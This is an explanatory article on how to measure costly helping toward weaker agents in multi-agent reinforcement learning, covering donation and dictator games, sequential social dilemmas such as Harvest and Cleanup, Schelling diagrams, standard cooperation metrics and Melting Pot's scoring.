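# Measuring costly helping in sequential social dilemmas and agent benchmark suites

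## What is costly helping, and what must a test of it measure?

Costly helping is an act that leaves the helper worse off than its best available alternative and leaves another agent better off. AI researchers look for it, and for prosocial behaviour that requires less sacrifice, by putting several artificial agents into one simulated world and recording what each earns. Some of these worlds are sequential social dilemmas, games of many steps in which every agent has an incentive to act selfishly, although all would do better if all cooperated. Melting Pot is a large suite of multi-player worlds for testing how agents behave among unfamiliar partners. In commons simulations, the agents, now often language models, harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they overuse it.

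Agents in all of these environments sometimes help one another. It is harder to tell whether they sacrifice anything by helping, and whether they make that sacrifice for a weaker agent, because a helpful act can also be the one that earns the helper the most reward.

### One small world

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error which actions earn it *reward*, a number it receives after each step. In a simple example, agent A stands between an apple tree and a lever, and agent B sits in a pen without a tree. At each step, A either picks an apple, for a reward of 1, or pulls the lever, which earns A nothing and drops three apples into B's pen. B eats them, for a reward of 1 each. The episode ends after ten steps.

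A's *policy* is how likely it is to pick or pull in each state of the world. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in one episode. If A always picks, its return is 10 and B's is 0. If A always pulls, its return is 0 and B's is 30. If A pulls one time in five, the returns average 8 for A and 6 for B. Training changes an agent's policy to raise its expected return. If A learns well from its own reward alone, it will therefore pick apples for all ten steps, and B's return will be 0.

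This orchard is a *Markov game*. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a separate reward function for each agent, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so when $\gamma = 1$ the discounted sum equals the total reward.

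Whether helping can be costly depends on the reward functions. In what Du and colleagues call the cooperative setting, all agents share one reward, so A cannot lose by feeding B. In the competitive setting, rewards sum to zero, so with two players the giver of a gift worth three would lose exactly three. A gift like the one in the orchard, where A gives up one apple and B gets something worth three, is possible only in the mixed-motive setting, where each agent has its own reward and interests partly conflict.

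### Cost, benefit and two games of giving

Write $c$ for the cost to the helper and $b$ for the benefit to the recipient. Both are differences between two futures. Let $Q_A(s,a)$ be the return A can expect from state $s$ if it takes action $a$ now and everyone then follows their policies, and let $Q_B(s,a)$ be B's expected return after that same action by A. If $h$ is the helpful act and $a^*$ is the best thing A could have done for itself instead, then

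$$c = Q_A(s,a^*) - Q_A(s,h), \qquad b = Q_B(s,h) - Q_B(s,a^*).$$

The act is costly helping when both numbers are positive. When helping takes many steps, such as a long walk to the lever, the comparison must be between whole policies. The cost $c$ includes everything that follows from the act, so an agent that gives up an apple now and gets two back later has not incurred a cost in this sense.

Game theorists model costly helping in its barest form as the *donation game*, in which a player may give up $c$ so that another player gains $b$, with $b > c > 0$. Suppose two players decide at once, with $c = 1$ and $b = 3$. Each ends up with 2 if both donate and with 0 if neither does. If only one donates, the donor loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each player does better by not donating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both donate than if neither does. This makes the game a prisoner's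 dilemma. Donating always lowers the donor's payoff by $c$, but in many prisoner's dilemmas the loss from helping depends on what the other player does. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, each player gets 11 if both help and 5 if neither does, and if only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 20. Helping therefore lowers a player's payoff by 5 if the partner is selfish and by 9 if the partner helps, so measuring the sacrifice requires knowing what the partner did.

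In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum and the other has no move. In the plain version, the recipient gains exactly what the giver gives up. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving. They gave 176 economics students a series of budgets in tokens. A token could be worth one point to the student who held it and three to the anonymous student who received it, or the reverse. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid it out.

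One of their budgets matches the orchard's terms, with 40 tokens worth 1 each if held and 3 if passed. Students passed 12.8 tokens on average, about a third. When the terms were reversed, so that a token was worth 3 if held and 1 if passed, they passed 8. But the students varied widely. About 23 percent were perfectly selfish across all their budgets, 14 percent always equalised the two payoffs, and 6 percent always gave the tokens to whichever person would get more from them. On the orchard's terms, those three types would pass 0, 10 and 40 tokens. Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, later ran dictator games with many more prices and found the same spread. A single donation at a single price would not have separated these types, which is a good reason to vary $c$ and $b$ when testing artificial agents too.

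### Four things that go by the name of prosocial

Biologists have argued about this vocabulary for decades, and their distinctions carry over well. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) sorted social acts by whether the actor and its neighbours gain or lose, and called an act altruistic when the actor loses and the neighbours gain. He measured gains and losses in fitness, roughly the number of offspring. He called the neighbours' gain per unit of the altruist's loss the *ratio of gain*, which is 3 in the orchard. In his model, natural selection can favour an altruistic act if this ratio exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the expected fraction of genes that the actor and the neighbour share by descent. The ratio must be above 2 for full siblings and above 4 for half-siblings, so giving at the orchard's ratio could evolve between full siblings but not between half-siblings.

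An act that benefits both parties falls outside Hamilton's altruism, and West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, call it *mutual benefit*. It is easy to mistake for sacrifice. In their example, a cooperator gives up $x$ to produce $3x$, which two individuals share equally. The cooperator gets $1.5x$ back, so it is $0.5x$ better off than if it had done nothing, even when its partner contributes nothing. But the idle partner gains $1.5x$, so the cooperator ends up with less than its partner. Some biologists call this "weak altruism". David Sloan Wilson defends a version of that view, arguing that the helper does worse within any mixed pair, so the trait needs selection between groups to spread. That may be a fair point about evolution, but to decide whether an agent gave something up, West and colleagues are right to compare its payoff with what it would have got by acting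 otherwise in the same group, rather than with what the others got.

*Reciprocity* is help that benefits the helper because the recipient, or someone else, returns it. Biologists long called it reciprocal altruism, a name West and colleagues reject because the helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime. The same individuals have to meet more than once and be able to recognise each other, conditions that many simulated worlds create without anyone intending it. Vampire bats seem to reciprocate. A bat that fails to feed can starve within days, and others in its group regurgitate blood for it, more readily if it recently fed them.

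*Restraint* means taking less from a shared resource than one could. Whether it is costly depends on how much more the resource then yields and how many people share it. Suppose A leaves one apple unpicked on a common tree, and the tree yields three more apples, which all the harvesters split equally. With two harvesters, A gets 1.5 apples back and gains overall, but with six, A gets only 0.5 back and loses. West and colleagues give the general rule for a public good. If each unit contributed returns $m$ units to a group of $N$, the contributor ends up with fewer resources when $m < N$. They add that even this contributor can come out ahead if better-stocked groups are more likely to survive. In the 1960s Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals restrain their birth rate to spare the group's food supply, but field studies found that they reproduced at whatever rate maximised their own lifetime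 success.

The last of the four is *unrepaid sacrifice*, in which the helper takes a net loss that nobody repays. It is the only one that is always costly helping. Restraint also qualifies when the helper's own share of the regrowth is worth less than what it left behind.

### Behaviour and motive

None of this mentions what the helper wants, and in everyday speech altruism is mostly about that. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, found four concepts under the one word. Their *behavioural altruism* requires a benefit to others, a cost to the agent, and no foreseeable way for the agent to get compensation. It is close to Hamilton's notion but allows any currency, such as money or apples. *Psychological altruism* requires that the act spring only from motives directed at another's welfare. (The remaining two are reproductive altruism, which is Hamilton's, and preference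 altruism, a preference for others' interests at some cost to oneself, whatever lies behind the preference.)

Costly helping and altruistic motives can each occur without the other. Sterile worker ants give up all reproduction for the colony, presumably without wanting to benefit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who rings the box office so that somebody else can have it. His motive is purely altruistic, but he loses nothing by helping.

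Artificial agents add a complication, because designers can write concern for others into the reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model an agent whose effective reward is its own reward plus a weight $\lambda$ times the average reward of the others. In the orchard, any $\lambda$ above 1/3 makes pulling the lever the better action by A's effective reward, even though A gives up an apple. If we measured cost in effective reward, A would have sacrificed nothing, and no well-trained agent ever could. Cost must therefore be measured in the game's own rewards, before anyone adds a term for other agents.

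The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports a proposal by Piccinini and Schulz that a desire for another's good acquired through reward is still altruistic, but only in a "non-classical" way. By that definition, any altruism an agent learns through reinforcement learning would be non-classical. Behavioural definitions avoid the dispute over which desires count as altruistic, and they suit simulated worlds, where rewards are recorded but motives are not. However, Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate, and that inferring which one requires further experiments.

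### Ways of being weaker

A weaker agent is one with less ability, fewer resources or less power than the helper. Such an agent is usually less able to repay help, but either condition can occur without the other.

An agent may lack *ability* because it moves slowly, sees less of the map, or has a worse policy. It may have a smaller *endowment*, starting with less or earning less from the same work. It may lack *power*, so that another agent's actions change its return but its own actions don't change the other agent's. It may be *dependent* on the helper for all its reward. Or it may be *unable to repay* because no action it can take would raise the helper's later return.

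The behavior of some coral reef fish shows why the last of these needs separate treatment. Small cleaner fish pick parasites from the mouths of much larger fish. When a predator attacks, the large fish sometimes waits for the cleaner to swim out before it flees, although swallowing the cleaner would be quicker. The cleaner is far weaker and, while it is in the large fish's mouth, at its mercy. Yet Robert Trivers, the biologist who developed the theory of reciprocal altruism, argued that the large fish waits because it benefits from coming back to be cleaned. On his account, the large fish helps a weaker animal, but the benefit of later cleanings makes up for the risk of waiting.

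The recipient in Andreoni and Miller's experiment is nearly the opposite case, a fellow student who is as able as the dictator and, as far as anyone knows, no poorer, but who cannot act in the game. Dictator games with students therefore isolate power and the inability to repay, and provide little evidence about charity to the poor. Relative wealth does seem to matter on its own. In one session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the split of tokens and let students lower the value of every token, which cut both people's payoffs. Of the 34 students, 8 and 7 did so on the two splits that favoured the other person, compared with 1 and 3 on the two that favoured themselves. A helper who has less than the recipient may therefore act quite differently from one who has more.

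Many models of multi-agent behaviour are built so that no agent is weaker than another. Villin and Dimitrakakis, for example, assume games that stay the same when the players swap places, so no agent has a structural advantage. They justify this by arguing that many real interactions, such as markets and football, are symmetric. This simplification is reasonable for estimating how much agents care about each other, but such games can't show how an agent treats another that the rules have made weaker.

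### Five requirements

A test of costly helping for weaker agents therefore has to meet five conditions.

1. The cost is known, and measured against the helper's best alternative. An agent that forgoes something it could not have got anyway has given up nothing. In practice someone has to run or calculate the episode without the help, holding the other agents' policies fixed, because a partner that is still learning changes the value of every alternative.
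2. The benefit is known, in the recipient's own reward. Pulling a lever that drops apples where B cannot reach them is a cost without a benefit.
3. The helper has no route to repayment, whether from the recipient, from onlookers or through the later state of a shared resource. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away about 23 percent when a token was worth the same to both people. Two studies with a stricter "double blind" procedure found average giving of 9 and 15 percent. The studies may differ in other ways, but some of the ordinary generosity was perhaps meant for an audience.
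4. The asymmetry is real. Some rule of the world, or some measured difference in skill, makes the recipient weaker, and the test states in which respect.
5. The score registers the recipient's gain. If it counts only the helper's return, every costly gift looks like a mistake.

### The same pull with and without repayment

The next example keeps $c = 1$ and $b = 3$ but gives B its own tree and lever. At every step, both agents simultaneously choose between picking an apple for themselves and sending three to the other. B plays tit-for-tat, helping on the first step and then copying A's previous action. A second version removes B's lever, and a third also removes its tree.

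| What B has | Returns if A pulls ten times | Returns if A never pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and lever, plays tit-for-tat | A 30, B 30 | A 13, B 9 |
| Tree only | A 0, B 40 | A 10, B 10 |
| Neither | A 0, B 30 | A 10, B 0 |

In all three rows, A pulls ten times and delivers thirty apples. In the top row, the first nine pulls are investments, since A gives up one apple each time and gets three back on the next step. Only the tenth is costly helping, because no step follows it, and A would have finished with 31 apples by picking one instead. If B returns a pull only with probability $p$, A still gains on average from pulling whenever $3\gamma p > 1$. Without discounting, this means B has to reciprocate more than one time in three.

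Without its lever, B cannot reciprocate, so A permanently loses one apple with each pull. This meets the first three requirements but only part of the fourth. B has no power over A, but it earns as much as A does when left alone, and after ten pulls it is rich. Removing the tree as well makes B poor and dependent. A's ten pulls then fit the definition, because A gives up ten apples so that a weaker agent can have thirty.

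Whether a test meets the fifth requirement depends on how the tester combines the agents' returns. A's return alone shows helping in the bottom row only as a drop from 10 to 0. The mean return of the two agents rises there from 5 to 15, which reflects the help, but it also rises in the top row, from 11 to 30, where A was mostly trading. An equality score, one minus the Gini coefficient of the returns, is worse. It is 0.5 whether A pulls ten times or never, because one agent has everything in both cases, and it is highest when A pulls two or three times. To see who gave what to whom, the tester needs each agent's return separately, along with what each would have earned had A kept picking apples.

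## Does cooperating in a sequential social dilemma involve sacrifice?

In the orchard, helping is a single action, and we know how much the helper loses by it. In most simulated worlds, cooperation is a pattern of behavior, such as leaving enough fruit on the trees for more to grow, and we can't tell from the rules alone how much an agent loses by cooperating. Many of these worlds are sequential social dilemmas, which by definition give agents a reason to stop cooperating. The definition doesn't settle whether an agent that keeps cooperating ends up worse off, which depends largely on what the other agents do.

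### From four payoffs to a simulated world

Suppose two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, and the game treats them alike. Each player gets $R$ (the *reward*) if both cooperate and $P$ (the *punishment*) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ (the *sucker's* payoff) and the defector gets $T$ (the *temptation*). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when

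$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and when players also have at least one of two motives to defect: *greed*, $T > R$, or *fear*, $P > S$. The condition $2R > T + S$ means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other.

In the donation game, $R = b - c$, $P = 0$, $S = -c$ and $T = b$. Both $R > P$ and $2R > T + S$ then reduce to $b > c$. Greed and fear both reduce to $c > 0$. The remaining condition, $R > S$, reduces to $b > 0$, which follows from the other two. So the donation game is a social dilemma exactly when $b > c > 0$.

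In a social dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up $T - R$ if the partner cooperates and $P - S$ if the partner defects, and only one of these amounts has to be positive. Leibo and colleagues give Chicken the payoffs $R = 3$, $S = 1$, $T = 4$ and $P = 0$. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 1 and would get 0 by defecting, so the exploited player does best for itself by cooperating. In their Stag Hunt, where $R = 4$ and $T = 3$, cooperating with a cooperator is also the selfish choice.

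A player can help without being helped in return only in the $S$ cell of the payoff table, where one player cooperates and the other does not. This help is a sacrifice only if $P > S$. In the $R$ cell of a prisoner's dilemma, each player gives up $T - R$ by not defecting but also receives the other's help. Because $R > P$, both do better than if both had defected. Likewise, when a whole population learns to cooperate, it moves from $P$ to $R$ and every member gains.

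Leibo and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the single choice between two actions with two sets of policies, because real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and requires skills that players may still be learning. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, the returns of cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the same inequalities. Since cooperation comes in degrees, the experimenter has to choose a behaviour to measure and two thresholds. For instance, policies that shoot at rivals less often than the lower threshold may count as cooperative, and those that shoot more often than the higher one as defecting.

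To estimate the payoffs, the experimenters train some agents in conditions that encourage cooperation and others in conditions that encourage defection. They then draw one policy for each player, run an episode, and enter the two returns in the matching cell of the table, repeating this until the averages settle. Each entry covers a whole episode, so it includes any benefit the cooperator gets back before the episode ends. If $P - S$ is positive, cooperating with a defector lowered the player's own return, at least compared with the defecting policies that the experimenters trained.

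### Five worlds

Researchers have used five grid worlds more than most others. In four of them, agents collect apples or coins worth 1 each, and in the fifth, Wolfpack, they hunt.

| World | Cooperative act | Who pays | Who gains | When the cooperator is repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Not shooting the rival | The peaceful player, who forgoes time alone with the apples | The rival | While the rival also holds its fire |
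| Wolfpack | Hunting close to the partner | The wolf that waits or makes a detour | Both wolves | At the capture |
| Coins | Leaving the other player's coins | The player who passes up a coin | The coin's owner | When the owner does the same, if it ever does |
| Harvest | Leaving apples so that more grow | The player who holds back | Everyone who picks nearby | After regrowth, if the others leave it a share |
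| Cleanup | Clearing waste from a river | The cleaner | Everyone in the apple field | When the cleaner gets to the field |

In *Gathering*, two hits from a player's beam remove its rival for a set time. A hit earns no reward directly, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples regrew and how long a hit player stayed out. Agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

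These 2017 agents had tiny neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But they do show that agents can be peaceful without sacrificing anything. When apples regrew very quickly, one agent could not collect them all, so it gained nothing by removing its rival. A lack of skill probably also explains some of the peace, since agents with larger networks shot more, and hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

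In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are present. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative because cooperation was the harder skill in this game. A wolf that finds the prey first and waits for its partner risks losing time, but if the partner arrives, both benefit because they collect the reward at the same moment. Depending on the radius and the size of the bonus, the payoffs formed a game of Chicken, a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

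*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced *Coins*, a game close to a donation game. Each coin has one of the two players' colours. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player who leaves such a coin gives up about 1 and spares the other player a loss of 2, and the other player may then collect the coin. *JaxMARL* (2023) points out that if both players ignore colour, each has an expected return of 0. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learn to grab every coin, while prosocial agents take only coins of their own colour.

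Coins has a real $S$ cell, but much of the research on it is about how to avoid ending up there. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that keeps a running total of what its partner gains by not cooperating. At each step it calculates

$$d = Q_B(s, a_B) - Q_B(s, a_B^C),$$

the difference between the partner's expected return from the action it took and from the cooperative action, $a_B^C$. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. If $a_B$ is the partner's best action, $d$ is the cost of helping as the previous section defined it, calculated on the assumption that both players cooperate afterwards. So researchers could already estimate that cost in 2017, with a learned $Q$ function or by playing the game forward, but they used it to deter selfishness rather than to measure sacrifice. A partner that leaves coins alone in the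 company of such an agent is protecting its own income. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports a similar effect with agents that imitated how often their partner took the wrong coins: the partners became more cooperative.

*Harvest* began as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and never regrow when there are none. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with at least three apples nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.005 with one. An empty spot therefore takes 20, 50 or 200 steps to refill on average, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

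Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone in an orchard learns restraint out of self-interest. In a group, it has to share the regrowth. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, added players one at a time, each learning only from its own reward. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive, but groups of five to seven stripped it. This fits the rule for public goods in the previous section, because the more agents share the regrowth, the less of it returns to the one that held back. The agents in small groups may therefore have shown restraint without sacrificing anything.

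In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. In Hughes and colleagues' version, new waste appears on about half of all steps until it covers 40 percent of the river, at which point no apples grow. Every episode starts just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and agents have to leave the apple field to do it, as *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) notes. In the version used by *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), firing the cleaning beam also subtracts 1 from the agent's reward.

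### Reading the cost off a Schelling diagram

With more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy, so researchers use a *Schelling diagram* instead. Let $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when $k$ of the $N$ players cooperate. The horizontal axis shows $\ell$, the number of *other* players who cooperate. One curve shows what a player gets by cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other shows what it gets by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. Hughes and colleagues use these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to $N$ players. Everyone must prefer universal cooperation both to universal defection and to being exploited, and defecting must yield a higher return than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

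The vertical gap between the curves is an estimate of the cost of cooperating:

$$c(\ell) = R_d(\ell) - R_c(\ell+1).$$

The same averages also give the total benefit to the other players. There are $\ell$ cooperators and $N-1-\ell$ defectors among them, so

$$b(\ell) = \ell\,[R_c(\ell+1) - R_c(\ell)] + (N-1-\ell)\,[R_d(\ell+1) - R_d(\ell)].$$

Cooperating is costly helping when it both lowers the agent's own payoff and benefits others. If the payoff curves for cooperating and defecting cross, whether cooperating is a sacrifice or in the agent's self-interest depends on how many other agents cooperate.

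The most systematic use of these diagrams is in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine environments, mostly rebuilt from Melting Pot so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. To check that each environment is a social dilemma, the team took cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and defectors from agents trained on individual rewards. They then averaged the returns of different mixes of the two over 30 episodes. Clean Up, Coop Mining and an arena version of the prisoner's dilemma mainly showed greed. Coins, Gift Refinement, Mushrooms and three versions of Harvest showed fear, and in these an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated.

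By that measure, restraint in Harvest is not a sacrifice when the other players cooperate. Willis and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for Melting Pot's Commons Harvest and found that defecting earned more reward no matter how many others cooperated. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different maps, growth rates and trained policies. But knowing that a game is called Harvest clearly isn't enough to tell how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating in it.

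The result for Coins is stranger, because a selfish player facing a cooperator can always gain 1 by picking up an extra coin, so a well-trained defector should earn at least as much as a cooperator. Guo, Shi and colleagues also class Coins as a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating. Perhaps their selfish agents had learned less well. A Schelling diagram compares cooperating with one trained alternative, which need not be the best available, so it can understate the sacrifice.

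An action that looks generous can serve the agent's own interest. In Melting Pot's Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2, split among all five players. Eating green instead of red gives the eater 0.6 less at first, but each kind spreads when somebody eats it, so the eater later gets a share of the extra green mushrooms that others eat. Willis and colleagues found that eating green was the best strategy even for a purely selfish agent, and that the group did best with one defector, so the game failed their test for a social dilemma.

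Schelling diagrams also assume that players are interchangeable and that only the number of cooperators matters, which is a more important limit here. If one player is slower or poorer than the rest, the averages no longer show how much payoff others give up by helping that player or how much that player gains.

### Is cleaning the river a sacrifice?

Of the five worlds, Cleanup is the best candidate for real sacrifice. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes it as "cleaners pay, all benefit". An agent that spends the whole episode cleaning the river eats nothing, while the others eat apples that would not have grown without its work.

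*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this view. It puts language models into a version of Cleanup where agents must find out which tools remove which waste. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. In teams of copies of one model, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents over the trials for nearly every model. One GPT-6-Sol agent cleared no waste in its first two trials, ate 10 and then 15 apples, and wrote itself a note to let the others clean while it harvested.

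The researchers then gave each of the five places to a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Claude had been the strongest model when each played with its own copies, so it was helping less capable agents, but there is no evidence that it cleaned *because* they were weaker.

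Guo, Fang and colleagues conclude that the cooperator sacrifices reward. That seems likely, but their comparison doesn't measure how much. Claude earned less than it did with more cooperative partners, and less than it would have if others had shared the work. The sacrifice it made by cleaning is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned with the same four partners.

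An invented example shows how far apart these figures can be. Suppose five agents share a field where 40 apples grow if one agent cleans for the whole episode, 20 if it cleans for half of it, and none if nobody cleans. The agents receive apples in proportion to the time they spend in the field. A single full-time cleaner gets nothing and the other four get 10 each, a gap of 10 apples. The cleaner gives up much less than that, because nobody would get any apples if it stopped cleaning. Its best alternative is to clean about half the time and earn roughly 2.2 apples, so by cleaning full time it gives up 2.2 and the others gain about 22 between them. Now suppose that another agent already cleans full time, and that each full-time cleaner adds 40 apples. An agent that also cleans full time gives up about 10, because it could have collected a quarter of the 40 apples that grow without its help.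 SocialJax found this greed pattern in Clean Up, where an agent gives up the most by cleaning when others already clean enough.

Selfish agents, trained only on their own rewards, sometimes clean. In one such group of seven in Willis and colleagues' experiments, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. The researchers then trained the agents under a contract that passed a fixed share of each agent's reward to the others. One became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. It gave up all direct reward from the game, but the contract gave it part of the reward for every apple the others ate.

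Claude's notes fit either reading. The instructions told each agent that only the apples it ate counted for it, and Claude wrote: "D never cleans. My best role is clearing G0" (light green waste). An agent that expects no apples unless it cleans might write that for purely selfish reasons. But the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, so an agent that cleaned a little less would still have had plenty to harvest. Claude's cleaning therefore probably did involve some sacrifice. Measuring how much would require rerunning the trials with Claude's agent harvesting more and the other four policies unchanged. The study also covered only three combinations of map and rules.

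Claude behaved differently in the Harvest version, where the same mixed team stripped the trees. It noted that the apples it left unpicked mostly went to others, and it stopped leaving them to regrow. Its earlier restraint seems to have been an investment in its own later harvest.

Hughes and colleagues also built *Dictate apples*, a grid-world version of the dictator game. Two agents occupy separate rooms, and all the apples start in the left one. The left agent can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room. It loses those apples, and the right agent can do nothing in return. Agents trained only on their own reward did not press the button, but agents with inequity aversion, a penalty for unequal earnings, did.

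### What the standard scores register

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, and proposed four. *Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents per step. *Equality* is the Gini-based score from the previous section. *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect rewards, so it is low if they strip the resource early. *Peace* is the average number of agents in play rather than serving a time-out after a hit. For $N$ agents with returns $R^i$ over $T$ steps,

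$$U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \quad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}, \quad S = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \quad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}[NT - X]}{T},$$

where $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward and $X$ is the total number of steps that agents spend in time-out. ($S$ and $P$ here are not the payoffs of the same name.)

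Suppose that in a 20-step episode a richer agent would earn 10 and a poorer one 2, and one of them gives up 1 so that the other gains 3.

| Measure | No gift (10 and 2) | Richer gives (9 and 5) | Poorer gives (13 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Equality | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Sustainability | depends on timing | rises if the gift arrives late | rises if the gift arrives late |
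| Peace | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Efficiency rises by the same amount whether the gift goes to the poorer agent or the richer one, and it would not change if the giver lost exactly what the recipient gained. Equality does depend on the direction of the gift, but it would also be 0.86 if, without any gift, the richer agent had missed an apple and the poorer one had found three. Equality may also vary little. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found high equality in Harvest under every training method it compared, including methods that left the group with much lower total rewards.

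Even sustainability, the measure closest to restraint, can rise because of conflict rather than because agents hold back for one another. Perolat and colleagues' agents collected many apples early in training, when they still moved almost at random. As they became better at harvesting, they stripped the orchard, and their harvest fell by more than half. Efficiency and sustainability then recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace declined. The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time and let the apples regrow. Without the beam, the orchard fared much worse.

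These four measures are still in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* apply them to agents whose policies are code written by a language model. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a single program controls every agent, so a high score may reflect a good division of labour without any separate agent deciding to give something up.

Some researchers also count cooperative acts. Hughes and colleagues count the waste cells that agents clean, and SocialJax uses a different count for each environment, such as the number of apples left on the map in Harvest. These counts measure what agents did, but not what they gave up or whether it helped. When Guo, Shi and colleagues trained agents to value others' rewards, some left so many apples unpicked in Harvest that the whole group earned less. The count of remaining apples went up, even though much of that restraint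 benefited nobody.

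## Does Melting Pot contain costly helping, and does its score reward it?

Agents that train together get used to one another, so a group that cooperates well may stop doing so when a stranger joins. Researchers at DeepMind built Melting Pot to test for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with over 80 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests. Some of these worlds let an agent give something up for another and get nothing back. But Melting Pot's main score counts only what the agents under test earn, so a gift to an agent outside that group lowers it.

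### How a Melting Pot test works

A *substrate* is a game world without its players: the map, the objects and the rules. Developers may train agents in a substrate for as long as they like and by any method. The agents they submit are the *focal population*. During the test, focal agents can't learn, and they fill only some of the player slots. The rest go to a *background population* of bots that the suite's designers trained in advance and that the focal agents have never met. A substrate with a particular set of bots is a *scenario*.

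The designers gave many of the bots a fixed character by rewarding them for chosen events, and sometimes by adding a short script that switches between trained behaviours. Some bots always give, some never do, and some give only as long as their partner does. This helps measure sacrifice because the tester knows whether a bot will repay a gift and can repeat the episode with the same bot.

In *resident mode*, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test is whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In *visitor mode*, the bots are in the majority, and a focal agent has to cope with their conventions. The 2021 version also had a *universalization mode*, in which copies of one focal policy filled every slot.

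The tester draws focal agents at random, so a population can't dependably score well by leaving all the sacrifice to a few of its members. If one agent in seven does all the helping, a draw may contain no helper or several. Leibo and colleagues intended to penalise this kind of specialisation.

Melting Pot's first version fully supported only games in which all players had the same abilities. Version 2.0 added *roles*, which determine what each player can see and do, so designers can now write one player's weakness into the rules.

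The main score is the *focal per-capita return*. With $m$ focal agents earning returns $R_i$, it is

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i .$$

Now suppose one focal agent does something that costs it $c$, and that the other focal agents gain $b_F$ in total and the bots gain $b_B$. The score changes by

$$\Delta \bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{b_F - c}{m}.$$

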